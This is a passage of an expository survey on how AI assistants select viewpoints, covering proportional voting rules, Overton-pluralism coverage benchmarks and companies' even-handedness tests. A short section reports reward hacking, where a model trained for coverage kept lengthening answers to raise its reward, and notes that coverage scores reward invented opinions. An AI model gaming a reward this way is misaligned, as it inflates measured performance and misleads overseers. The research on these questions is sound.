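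The fourth condition can fail. On the blocked slate with eight places, the quota is half a participant. Participants 1 and 2 each pay 1/3 for *c*₁ and 1/3 for *c*₂, so each statement receives 2/3, more than the permitted 1/2. No other payments would satisfy all the conditions. If *c*₁ and *c*₂ receive at most 1/2 each, the two participants spend at most 1 between them and keep at least 1. One of them then has a reserve of at least 1/2, which violates the third condition for *c*₃ or *c*₄.

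The repaired slate, with *c*₃ in place of *c*₁₀, does have valid payments:

| | Reserve | *c*₁ | *c*₂ | *c*₃ | Each of *c*₅ to *c*₉ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Participant 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Participants 3 and 4, each | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Total received | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1/3 |

No statement receives more than 0.5. The only supporter of the missing *c*₄ has 0.4 in reserve, and the two supporters of the missing *c*₁₀ have 1/3 between them. PAV gives this slate and the blocked one the same score, 7.9, because the score does not depend on who would have to share the cost of each statement.

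Becker and colleagues therefore score the payments as well as the slate. Their measure, harmonic entropy, is higher when the split is more even. A participant who splits their money evenly over two statements and a reserve scores 1 + 1/2, as under PAV, while a split of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 scores about 1.30.

The measure is designed so that adding an approved statement raises a participant's score by exactly their reserve. The participant cuts their largest amounts to a common level and moves what this frees to the new statement, with the level chosen so that the new statement receives the same amount. The split of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 becomes 5/18, 5/18 and 1/6, plus 5/18 for the new statement. The score rises by 1/2, the largest amount before the change, which is the reserve under condition 2.

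For each slate, the harmonic entropy rule finds the payments with the highest total score among those that meet conditions 1, 2 and 4. It then picks the slate with the highest total. The remaining task is to show that this slate also meets condition 3, and the proof does so with a swap:

1. Suppose condition 3 fails, so the supporters of some missing statement *c* hold at least *n*/*k* in reserve. Adding *c* then raises the total score by at least *n*/*k*. If *c* would receive too much money, scaling the change back restores condition 4 and still leaves a gain of *n*/*k*.
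2. The slate now has *k* + 1 statements, so one has to go. Let participants spend their reserves on approved statements that are still below the limit. All the money in the system amounts to *n*, so the statement with the least receives at most *n*/(*k* + 1).
3. Remove that statement, and let each supporter keep what they were paying for it as their new reserve. The score falls by at most *n*/(*k* + 1).

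The swap raises the score by at least *n*/*k* − *n*/(*k* + 1) = *n*/(*k*(*k* + 1)), so the original slate did not have the highest score. Per participant, this is the margin Berker and colleagues had found by computer.

Finding the slate with the highest score is NP-hard, but the argument works for any slate that no single swap improves by that much. A program can find one in polynomial time by starting from any slate and making such swaps until none remain. It computes the scores with linear programs. For five places, the bound in the proof is 137 swaps, however many people take part.

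### Short slates and the choice of rule

An assistant that shows seven viewpoints or fewer does not need the new rule, because PAV already guarantees a core-stable slate at that length. It also does not need to find the slate with the highest PAV score. Peters shows that for *k* up to 7, any slate whose PAV score no single swap improves is in the core, and a program can find a core-stable slate in time proportional to *m*²*n*, where *m* is the number of statements. If the program ignores swaps that gain less than 1/*k*² points per participant, the slate still satisfies EJR but may be blocked. A threshold ten times smaller avoids this.

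The Method of Equal Shares guarantees less than PAV here, since it can pick a blocked slate at *k* = 7. On longer slates, PAV still gives a partial guarantee: no coalition can use its share of the places to more than double the number of statements each member approves of.

PAV also provides some protection against errors in the ballots. For slates of up to five statements, it satisfies a stricter version of the core based on the Droop quota, *n*/(*k* + 1), in which a group can claim a place once it exceeds that number. With 1,000 participants and five places, at most 166 people can then prefer any single statement to the whole slate, while an objection under the ordinary quota needs 200 people. At least 34 ballots would have to be wrong for such an objection to succeed, which is a thin margin if a model has predicted all the ballots. At six places PAV can violate the stricter version, but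 Becker and colleagues prove that a slate satisfying it always exists and that a program can find one in polynomial time.

### Checking someone else's slate

Outside auditors face a harder task than designers. Deciding whether a slate is in the core is coNP-complete, and Peters notes that this remains hard even if nobody approves more than six statements and no statement has more than two supporters. Core+ is easier to check, because an auditor can use a linear program to search for valid payments. A developer could also publish the payments with the slate, and anyone with the ballots could then confirm the result by addition.

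For short slates, the difficulty is mostly theoretical. With 100 statements and five places, a computer can try every set that could be proposed, since there are fewer than 80 million. The search also settles cases that the linear program leaves open, because a slate can fail core+ even if no ordinary coalition can block it. Both methods need a fixed list of statements, so neither can detect a coalition that would prefer a statement nobody has written.

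### Ratings, word limits and rankings

The existence theorem depends on yes-or-no approvals. If participants rate statements on a scale and a slate's value to them is the sum of their ratings, the core can be empty. A small case with six participants, six statements and three places shows how. The first three participants rate *a*, *b* and *c* as follows and give every other statement 0:

| Participant | *a* | *b* | *c* |
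|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The other three rate *d*, *e* and *f* in the same pattern. Any slate of three has at most one statement from one of these two sets. If it contains *a* but neither *b* nor *c*, participants 2 and 3 can block it, because both rate *c* above *a* and together they meet the quota of two. Replacing *a* with *c* doesn't help, because participants 1 and 2 would then demand *b*, and if *b* replaced *c*, participants 1 and 3 would demand *a*.

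*Core Up-To-One for Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (Skowron, 2026) extends harmonic entropy to such ratings and proves a slightly weaker guarantee. If the highest possible rating counts as 1, there is always a slate on which no coalition can raise every member's total by 1 or more. In the example, the objectors gain only a third of a point each, so the guarantee allows the slate. A full point can still be a large loss on a short slate, where many people may find only one or two statements they rate highly. *Strengthening Proportionality in Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (2026) gives a polynomial-time method for a weaker condition, which also ignores shortfalls of up to one item.

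Skowron's result also covers statements of different lengths under a limit on the whole text. If approvals are yes-or-no and people judge a text by how many statements they approve, they can gain only whole statements, so his guarantee is the exact core. This changes if people count approved words instead, as they might if a majority opinion should fill its share of the text. *A Tight Bound on the Approximate Core for Participatory Budgeting* (Langevin, Narayan and colleagues, 2026) describes a counterexample by Jan Maly, which fits a limit of 90 words. Three participants are entitled to 30 words each. Each has a 10-word and a 30-word statement that only they approve, and each pair shares a 50-word statement.

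A slate can contain at most one shared statement, because two would exceed the limit. If it contains none, each participant must have their own 30-word statement, or they would object alone. But then any two can spend their 60 words on their shared statement and go from 30 approved words to 50. If the slate contains a shared statement, say that of participants 1 and 2, participant 3 must still have their 30-word statement. That leaves ten words, so at least one of the first two, say participant 1, has exactly 50 approved words. Participants 1 and 3 can then propose their own shared statement plus participant 1's 10-word statement. Participant 1 goes from 50 approved words to 60, and participant 3 goes from at most 40 to 50. Every slate therefore faces an objection.

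The usual remedy is to divide every coalition's share by some factor. Langevin and colleagues prove that 7/6 is enough for three participants and that no smaller factor always works. For any number of participants, the best factor they report is 6.24, down from 32. This guarantee has little value for a short slate. If five statements of 20 words each fill a 100-word answer, dividing by 6.24 entitles even the whole population to only 16 words, which is less than one statement, so no group could object to any slate.

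Rankings cause a similar problem. They are natural if each participant needs only one statement that represents them well, and Remesh already asks people to pick the better of two answers. The corresponding condition is local stability, which *The Condorcet Principle for Multiwinner Elections* (2017) studies for ranked ballots. A slate is locally stable if no group that fills a quota ranks the same missing statement above everything on the slate. The six participants above show that such a slate may not exist, since participants 2 and 3 rank *c* above every statement on a slate that has only *a* from their set. *Coalitions, Stability, and Majority Jackpots* (2026) reports that deciding whether an election has a locally stable slate is NP-complete, and identifies relaxed versions of the condition that designers can always satisfy.

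Balanced justified representation avoids the cycle because a group can complain only if all its members rate the missing statement at or above some common level and their assigned statements below it. If participant 3 is assigned to *a*, they rate it 2. Participant 2 rates the missing *c* no higher than 2, so no such level exists and participants 2 and 3 have no complaint.

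## The case for covering every reasonable viewpoint

Proportional conditions and core stability allow a slate to leave out the 18 members of C in the running example. Supporters of coverage object because they want an answer to include every reasonable viewpoint. In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) named this standard Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.

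Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. They call an answer reasonable if there is "suggestive, but inconclusive, evidence" for it, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. Developers may add their own restrictions, for instance on safety grounds. The Overton window for a question is the set of all reasonable answers, and a response is Overton-pluralistic if it contains or synthesises all of them.

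The main reason given for covering every reasonable viewpoint is that a model that presents only one may choose it arbitrarily or with a bias. Advice is a particular concern because models often give it confidently but inconsistently, and it affects what users go on to think. An answer with several conflicting judgements should encourage users to deliberate. This argument is based on what readers need rather than what participants are owed, and an uncommon consideration can be as useful to a reader's thinking as a common one.

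Whether a view counts as reasonable still depends partly on its popularity. A rare view about facts can qualify on evidence, but it is less clear what would count as evidence for a moral view about conscription, so such a view may need enough supporters to qualify. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping the replies, and polling people on which are reasonable, with a minimum level of support. The choice of minimum matters a great deal because, if it were 20% in the running example, coverage would protect only A and B, the same two groups that JR protects.

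Coverage can also create false balance, where a fringe position seems as well supported as a common one. Sorensen and colleagues propose stating how much support or certainty each answer has, but they note that language models at the time struggled to do this.

### Measuring coverage

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned the definition into a score. For a model *M* and a question *x* with the Overton window *W*(*x*),

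coverage(*M*, *x*) = (number of viewpoints in *W*(*x*) that the response represents) / |*W*(*x*)|.

A response covers a viewpoint if most people who hold it feel that the response represents their view. The model's OvertonScore is its average coverage across all questions. This score counts every viewpoint equally, so for questions with many rare views, Poole-Dayan and colleagues add a weighted version that counts each viewpoint in proportion to the number of people who hold it.

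They illustrate the difference with a question about gun control, on which they found six viewpoints. A response might represent only two of them: that laws should be stricter, which about 61% of participants held, and a mixed position, which about 5% held. Its coverage would be 2/6, or 0.33, but its weighted coverage would be about 0.66. OpenAI's o4-mini had these scores in their data, while the other seven models represented none of the six viewpoints.

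### Coverage on the running example

If each group in the running example holds one viewpoint, an answer achieves full coverage by including at least one statement from each group.

| Slate | Coverage | Weighted coverage | EJR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 A | 0.33 | 0.60 | fails |
| 1 A, 1 B, 3 C | 1 | 1 | fails |
| 3 A, 2 B | 0.67 | 0.82 | passes |
| 4 A, 1 B | 0.67 | 0.82 | passes |
| 3 A, 1 B, 1 C | 1 | 1 | passes |

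Neither standard implies the other. The slate with three C-statements has full coverage, but it gives most of the places to the smallest group. The slate with three A-statements and two B-statements satisfies EJR but includes no C-statements. PAV's slate, in the last row, meets both standards.

Weighting the viewpoints does not make coverage proportional, because a group's second and third statements still add nothing to it. In this example, weighted coverage is the share of participants who approve at least one statement on the slate. A slate that maximises this share always satisfies JR. If a full quota of people agreed on a missing statement and approved nothing on the slate, at most *n* − *n*/*k* participants would approve anything on it. Removing at least one of the *k* statements would then leave fewer than *n*/*k* of those participants with no approved statement, so replacing it with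 the missing one would raise the share. But maximising the share does not guarantee EJR, as the second row shows.

The two standards conflict more sharply when there are more viewpoints than places on the slate. Suppose the 18 members of C split into six groups of three, each with its own view, which makes eight viewpoints in total. A slate of five can then cover at most 5/8 of them. It can do this with one A-statement, one B-statement and three C-statements, which represent 91 people, or with five C-statements, which represent only 15, provided each C-statement expresses a different view. EJR still requires three A-statements and one B-statement, which leaves room for one C-view and limits coverage to 3/8.

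Full coverage therefore suits answers whose length can grow with the number of viewpoints. Its results also depend on how finely someone divides opinion into viewpoints. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that when every perspective has equal weight, splitting one into two can increase its influence even though nobody has changed their mind. Extended justified representation (EJR) avoids this problem because it counts people rather than viewpoints.

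### Whether people feel represented

To measure coverage, Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited 1,208 people in the United States, in proportions that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity and also reflected political party. They used 60 questions. Fifteen were political, on topics such as tariffs and the death penalty, and 45 concerned everyday values, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. Each participant took three questions and did three things for each:

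1. They wrote a short reply of their own.
2. They read the responses of eight models and rated from 1 to 5 how well each represented their perspective.
3. They voted on at least ten replies by other participants.

The researchers then used a version of Polis's method to sort participants into opinion groups by these votes. They repeated the sorting with different settings and kept the result that separated the groups most clearly. There were an average of 9.6 groups on the political questions and 7.1 on the others. Members approved 85% of the replies they saw from their own group and 49% of those from other groups, so the groups were distinct but overlapped. The researchers counted a response as covering a group's viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4 ("mostly represented").

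Adjusted for differences between questions, the eight models' scores averaged 0.39, ranging from 0.35 for Google's Gemma 3 to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. The weighted average was 0.48. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight responses represented it would raise the score to only 0.687, or 0.768 with weights.

A model that represented only the largest group on every question would have a weighted score of 0.524. Seven of the eight models scored lower, and DeepSeek V3 scored only slightly higher, at 0.530. So the models often failed to satisfy even people with the most common viewpoint. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings vary more within large groups, whose members may disagree about whether a response represents the view they share.

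A response can include a view and still get a low score. A supporter of conscription might find their position in an answer but rate the answer 3 because the next paragraph argues against that position. Scores are much higher when a response only has to mention something. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) adapted the measure to medical dilemmas with two possible recommendations, checking whether models discussed the values in favour of each, and found an average score of 0.86. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compares book reviews by people and by models. Gemini 2.5, writing as different personas, covered 98% of the topics that human reviewers raised, but all the models covered far fewer of the reviewers' perspectives on those topics.

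The unweighted score can also depend on very few people. On the death penalty, DeepSeek R1's response represented four of the nine groups, for a coverage of 0.44, but its weighted coverage was only 0.066. About 60 people answered each question, so those four groups contained one person each. This study treated every group, even a group of one, as a reasonable viewpoint, whereas Sorensen and colleagues wanted to use a poll to decide which answers are reasonable.

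### Newer models

All eight models came out by April 2025. Poole-Dayan and colleagues scored later models without a new survey by using Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict how each participant would rate a response, based on what that participant had written and how they had rated other responses. On the political questions, xAI's Grok-4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 scored 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188, while o4-mini remained the highest at 0.362.

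These predictions missed the true rating by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale, hardly better than the 0.70 from averaging a person's other ratings. The resulting model rankings had a correlation of 0.88 with those from human ratings, but there was one large error, which raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 0.226 to 0.329 and its rank from seventh to second.

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, report that GPT-5.4 scored 0.441 on all 60 questions when explicitly prompted for pluralism. They used an adjusted version of the benchmark and a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the judge. By the same measure, a Llama model with three billion parameters scored 0.394, as high as the average for the much larger models in the human study. Scores from the two studies are therefore probably not comparable, and 0.441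 is weak evidence that coverage has improved since 2025.

### Coverage and perceived neutrality

An answer with more viewpoints does not necessarily look more neutral. An earlier project, Model Slant, asked people to compare pairs of responses and judge their political slant. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared its results with their own for the seven models and 15 questions in both datasets. Models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted towards the Democrats, with a correlation of −0.41. The model with the highest coverage on these questions, o4-mini, was the second most slanted in Model Slant's full ranking.

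The proposed explanation for the correlation is that a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while omitting minority views, whereas an answer with several definite positions can seem biased. This is plausible, but with only seven models, a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance. The safer conclusion is that a good neutrality score does not establish good coverage. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) proposes a rival measure, equal approval from opposing groups, partly because adding one group's view can reduce another group's approval of the answer.

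### When the user reveals an opinion

Coverage can also depend on what the user has already said. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) tested this with a framework called PluralEval. Mundada, Surana and colleagues collected about 1,200 threads from three Reddit forums, on economics, politics, and whether people had behaved badly in personal disputes. They split the comments into single claims, grouped claims that expressed the same opinion, and summarised each group. They then asked models to list opinions people might have on the same topic and measured how many of the Reddit opinions appeared in the list.

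When the prompt revealed the user's own belief, coverage fell because the models left out opposing opinions. The prompt explicitly asked for a range of opinions, so the drop may be larger when a user asks an ordinary question, though Mundada and colleagues did not test that. Leaving out opposing opinions is a serious fault by the standard's own reasoning, because people who have already made up their minds gain the most from views they have not considered.

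The models also became worse at judging which opinions were popular. In one test on the personal disputes, GPT-4.1 had to pick the opinion with more votes from each pair, and its accuracy fell from 77.4% to 71.2% when the prompt included a belief. This weakens the proposed remedy for false balance, because a model that misjudges support cannot report it accurately. Reddit's users are disproportionately male and its votes are not an opinion poll, so the exact figures apply only to that site.

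### Training a model for coverage

Prompting is the simplest way to get more viewpoints, but developers can also train for them. An early method, *Modular Pluralism* (2024), combined a main model with smaller ones trained on texts from particular communities. Fu and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning on a single model, which writes several responses to each prompt and learns to favour those with higher rewards. Their training data pairs everyday situations with lists of perspectives, and the reward has three parts:

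- Up to 1.5 points for coverage, the share of listed perspectives that the response matches. A program measures how similar the sentences are and allows each sentence to match only one perspective.
- Up to 0.3 points for uniqueness, the number of distinct perspectives in the response divided by the number of perspectives it presents.
- Up to 0.2 points for following the required format.

On their version of the benchmark, this raised the score of Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, to 0.428, compared with 0.337 when they only prompted it for pluralism. Modular Pluralism scored 0.389. The trained model was not instructed to include several views, yet it scored close to the much larger GPT-5.4.

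Without the uniqueness reward, a smaller model's responses kept getting longer during training, which Fu and colleagues describe as reward hacking, or writing more to gain coverage. The extra text did not help on a separate test of whether responses expressed the listed perspectives, where the model scored 53.9 without the uniqueness reward and 54.6 with it.

Another limitation is that a language model wrote the listed perspectives, and people only reviewed them afterwards. Training therefore rewards a model for matching another model's account of what people might believe. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the data may favour the values of majority groups, which would undermine the main purpose of coverage.

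### Inventing views to raise the score

Critics can object that coverage rewards a model for inventing opinions. A response that lists 30 positions is more likely to include the six that people hold than one that lists only six, and the formula doesn't penalize the other 24. Fu and colleagues' reward has the same gap, because it discourages repetition but doesn't penalize a distinct view that matches nothing on the list.

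Wu and Bodhwani answer the objection by pairing coverage with a second measure, validity. If *H* is the set of viewpoints that people support and *R* is the set in the response,

coverage = |*R* ∩ *H*| / |*H*| and validity = |*R* ∩ *H*| / |*R*|.

They use the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets, with three supported positions: expand them broadly, expand them with exemptions, or keep current access. A response that included all three plus three invented ones would have a coverage of 1 but a validity of only 1/2. They also call for removing duplicates, so that two phrasings of one position don't count as two. Models may need help with this, since *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from online debates, found that models tend to overestimate the number of viewpoints.

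Both measures depend on deciding when two texts express the same view. Mundada and colleagues, who also use both measures, had a language model decide this and compared its decisions with human raters' on 100 pairs. The model agreed with the raters 80% of the time, and most of its errors were treating related but subtly different opinions as the same. Such errors make an answer look more complete and better supported than it is.

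Validity also penalises answers that include rare views, which coverage is supposed to protect. If 1% of the population holds a view, a random sample of 60 people, about the number who answered each question in the human study, will miss it 55% of the time. An answer that includes the view then loses validity as though the model had made it up. Larger samples would help, and so would asking participants which views they find reasonable as well as which they hold, because people can find a view reasonable without holding it.

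## How deployed assistants balance viewpoints

The companies that run the main assistants use simpler rules than proportionality or full coverage. Most are balance heuristics, such as "give both sides equal depth", which don't guarantee that any particular group's view will appear in the answer.

### What the companies ask for

Anthropic trains its assistant, Claude, to treat political viewpoints "with equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor". Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes how. In character training, the company rewards the model for responses that reflect a chosen set of values and traits. It repeats the principle in the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation on Claude.ai. According to Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating*, these instructions tell Claude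 to avoid unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric, to use neutral terms, and to be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test". A model passes if it describes a political view so accurately that its holders agree with the description. This is close to an approval in the election model, because the people who hold a view decide whether a text represents it. However, Anthropic's published scores come from a language model acting as the judge.

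In the October 2025 version of its rules, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) asks for "a balanced response from an objective point of view" by default. Users can also request an argument for any position on the spectrum of opinion, such as limiting city buildings to three storeys. The model should never avoid a topic only because it is controversial, since OpenAI regards refusal as an implicit endorsement of the status quo.

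The rules make an exception for questions with "no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective". If a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the model should answer yes, and a reply about "many differing perspectives" breaks the rules. The model therefore has to decide whether a question has a valid opposing view before balancing views, much as full coverage depends on deciding which views are reasonable. This decision is easy for a question like conscription, but for many others it matters more than the balancing that follows.

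Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can override the default. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI has publicly committed never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* repeats this commitment. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, but the summaries in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change to the rules on balance.

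Meta said it wanted Llama 4, released in April 2025, to be able to articulate both sides of a contentious issue. That wording implies that there are two sides, while OpenAI's term "spectrum" implies that opinions lie along a line. Anthropic's principle could apply to any number of viewpoints, but the company's main test uses two.

### How a paired-prompt test works

In a paired-prompt test, the tester gives a model two opposite requests and compares the responses. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives an example about the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010. One prompt asks the model to argue that the law strengthens healthcare, and the other asks it to argue that the law weakens healthcare. Anthropic's version has three steps:

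1. The tester sends each prompt to the model in a separate conversation.
2. A grader, which is itself a Claude model, judges whether the two responses have comparable depth and quality. If the model writes three full paragraphs in defence of the law but only a few bullet points against it, the pair does badly on even-handedness.
3. The grader also records whether the responses acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refused either request.

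Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) describes a set of 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics and nine types of task. The tasks include writing a humorous story that argues a political position and convincing the user of one.

The table lists published even-handedness scores. The November 2025 scores come from Roytburg and from Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, which give slightly different figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

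| Model | Published | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2025 | 97% |
| xAI's Grok 4 | November 2025 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | 94% or 95% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | November 2025 | 89% |
| Meta's Llama 4 | November 2025 | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April 2026 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 95% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, no system prompt | September 2026 | 98.3% |
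| Claude Mythos 5, no system prompt | September 2026 | 94.9% |

Anthropic tested both Mythos models without a system prompt, so their scores reflect training alone. Mythos 5.1 improved mainly on the humorous stories and the requests to convince the user. It also refused 2.1% of political prompts, down from 5.1% for Mythos 5. On Claude.ai, where the system prompt includes an instruction to be even-handed, Fable 5.1 (Mythos 5.1 with more safeguards) did about as well as other recent Claude models. Comparisons between dates are less reliable because Anthropic occasionally updates the test.

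The score also depends on the grader. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, published by Anthropic, reports a check in which GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one stated only that the issue was complex and disputed, or when one side got a clearer and more persuasive case. Claude gave such pairs lower scores. The two graders differed most on Llama 4, so its score of 66% is the least certain figure from November 2025.

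Even a perfect grader would miss a view that neither prompt mentions. For example, some Americans want to replace the Affordable Care Act with a single public insurer. A model could praise the law for insuring more people in one response and criticise it for raising premiums in the other, at equal length and with equal care, and the pair would get full marks without ever mentioning a public insurer. The check for opposing views might not catch the omission either, because a sentence about the other prompt's position could satisfy it.

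Each paired prompt asks for one side, so the test measures whether a model helps both sides equally, which is slightly different from how it selects viewpoints. An open question, such as whether a law was a good idea, leaves that selection to the model. A model could give two advocates equal help, which is valuable in itself, and still answer the open question with a lopsided selection of viewpoints.

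### OpenAI's test of single answers

OpenAI's own test, described in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), comes closer to measuring selection because it grades each answer separately. It has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five questions per topic written from different political perspectives: liberal and emotionally charged, mildly liberal, neutral, mildly conservative, and conservative and emotionally charged. On immigration, for example, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged conservative one includes the claim that the country "is being invaded" and is about why the country doesn't use the military.

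GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, grades the answers for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint in political terms;
- amplifying the political slant of the question;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering viewpoints asymmetrically;
- refusing to answer without a valid reason.

Only asymmetric coverage concerns which viewpoints an answer includes. OpenAI defines it as emphasising one perspective or omitting others where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", unless the user asked for one side. This definition could in principle catch a missing third view, but the grader must identify that view and judge it legitimate. The grader, GPT-5 thinking, was also one of the models tested. If it doesn't produce a viewpoint when it answers, it may well not detect that the viewpoint is missing when it grades.

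The worst scores for older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. All the models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones. Asymmetric coverage was among the three most common faults.

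OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. It acknowledges that most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, so the figure is weak evidence of how the model handles contested questions. The test results are also dated, since OpenAI had retired all four models from ChatGPT by the end of August 2026.

### Neutrality as a condition of government contracts

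In the United States, neutrality is now a federal contract requirement as well as a company policy. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which concerns the language models federal agencies buy. Vought (2025), director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget, issued guidance on the order that December in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*.

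The order sets two principles. Truth-seeking requires models to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty. Ideological neutrality requires them to be nonpartisan tools, and developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them. This second principle restricts slants that are both deliberate and hidden, but it doesn't define a balanced answer. An agency chatbot with undisclosed instructions to oppose affirmative action, as in OpenAI's example, would probably violate it.

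Vought gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Every new contract for a language model must include the principles, and an agency can terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies must request basic documents and a channel for complaints. They may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests, such as a set of prompt pairs on political topics. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

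The Department of Energy (2026) turned the principles into a contract clause in instructions of the same title to its contracting officers. Under the clause, an AI system may not, by default, "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint." Contractors must test for bias, with prompt pairs where feasible, and recheck compliance every year. If they fail to correct a problem, the department can withhold payment.

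The department's wording is broader than the order's because it covers unintended slant. It is also hard to satisfy literally when an answer has room for only a few viewpoints. Leaving a view out of every answer surely disfavours it, but a model that did this could still pass every prompt-pair test in which neither prompt expressed that view. The wording also leaves unclear whether giving a more popular view more space counts as favouring it. If it does, the wording rules out proportional slates in government chatbots.

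Critics question whether the order is neutral. Axios observes that the order's definition of bias leans towards the government's own position on contentious issues, including diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. Roytburg reports that the order calls these programmes a threat to reliable AI. A contractor could then face conflicting demands to take no side in a dispute and to avoid a view the government has rejected.

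### Reasons for preferring balance

The companies defend balance mainly on grounds of trust and autonomy. OpenAI reasons that people can use ChatGPT to learn and explore ideas only if they trust it to be objective. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* says the goal on contested subjects is to help users explore several perspectives, without offering a single answer. Anthropic likewise wants people to reach their own conclusions. OpenAI also doesn't want to decide moral questions for society at large. It gives this reason when explaining which instructions its models should obey, but the reason applies equally to viewpoints, since a company that ranked moral positions by merit would be deciding those questions for society.

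Balance also has practical advantages. A designer can state the rule in one sentence of a system prompt, and a reader can spot obvious imbalance from the answer alone. Because the rule needs no opinion data, it works on new disputes as well as on those polled for decades, and nobody can gain extra space by flooding a survey with false replies. A proportional slate on conscription, by contrast, requires someone to choose a reference population and find out or predict what its members think.

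The same sentence also works in every country, including those with few reliable polls. OpenAI reports early results in which the main kinds of bias were consistent across regions, and infers that its test generalises globally. But the test began with US English, and many of its topics came from US party platforms. The comparison Anthropic published in November 2025 also centred on US politics. Models may well show the same kinds of bias everywhere, but the sides in a dispute vary by country. In a country where five parties hold different positions on military service, a rule about "both sides" doesn't specify which two to present.

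Fisher and colleagues argued in 2025 that true political neutrality in AI is impossible but that developers can approximate it. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief on their approach, lists eight techniques for doing so, which apply to single outputs, whole AI systems, or the wider ecosystem of AI systems. The brief calls for research into which techniques developers already use, which are feasible and which users value.

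This argument is persuasive for viewpoint selection, because every short answer leaves something out and every reason for leaving it out can be disputed. Some selections are still better than others. An answer that gives opponents of conscription a full paragraph is closer to neutral than one that gives them a single grudging sentence.

According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andy Hall, a researcher there who studies how people perceive slant in AI answers, thinks a neutral stance could unintentionally reinforce the status quo. OpenAI makes the same argument against refusing to answer, so he and OpenAI disagree about whether a balanced answer avoids this effect. Hall sees no clean solution and advises companies to decide which values they consider non-negotiable. He also likes the idea of separate models for different political views, because no single company would then seem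 to dictate values to everyone. But users would choose their own slant, and each might see fewer viewpoints than a balanced assistant would show.

### Equal space on the running example

If neutrality is a matter of degree, the fairness conditions from voting theory are one way to compare how closely assistants approximate it. Suppose an assistant treats A and B as the two sides in the running example and gives them equal space. With five places, it could show two A-statements, two B-statements and a neutral introduction that doesn't count as anyone's view, which would leave the 18 members of C without a statement.

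This slate satisfies justified representation (JR) because everyone in A and B approves something on it and C is smaller than the quota of 20. It fails PJR because the 60 members of A fill three quotas and agree on at least three statements but get only two. It therefore also fails the stricter conditions EJR, EJR+ and core stability, and A can block it by proposing three of its own statements. It fails balanced justified representation too, because the two A-statements can represent only 40 people, which leaves 20 members of A, a full quota, with no statement they approve left to represent them. The slate's PAV score is 123, compared with 150 for the best slate.

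The result changes with the length of the answer:

| Places | Equal-space slate | Quota | JR | PJR, EJR, EJR+ and core stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 A, 1 B | 50 | passes | passes |
| 4 | 2 A, 2 B | 25 | passes | passes |
| 5 | 2 A, 2 B, 1 neutral | 20 | passes | fails |
| 6 | 3 A, 3 B | 16⅔ | fails | fails |

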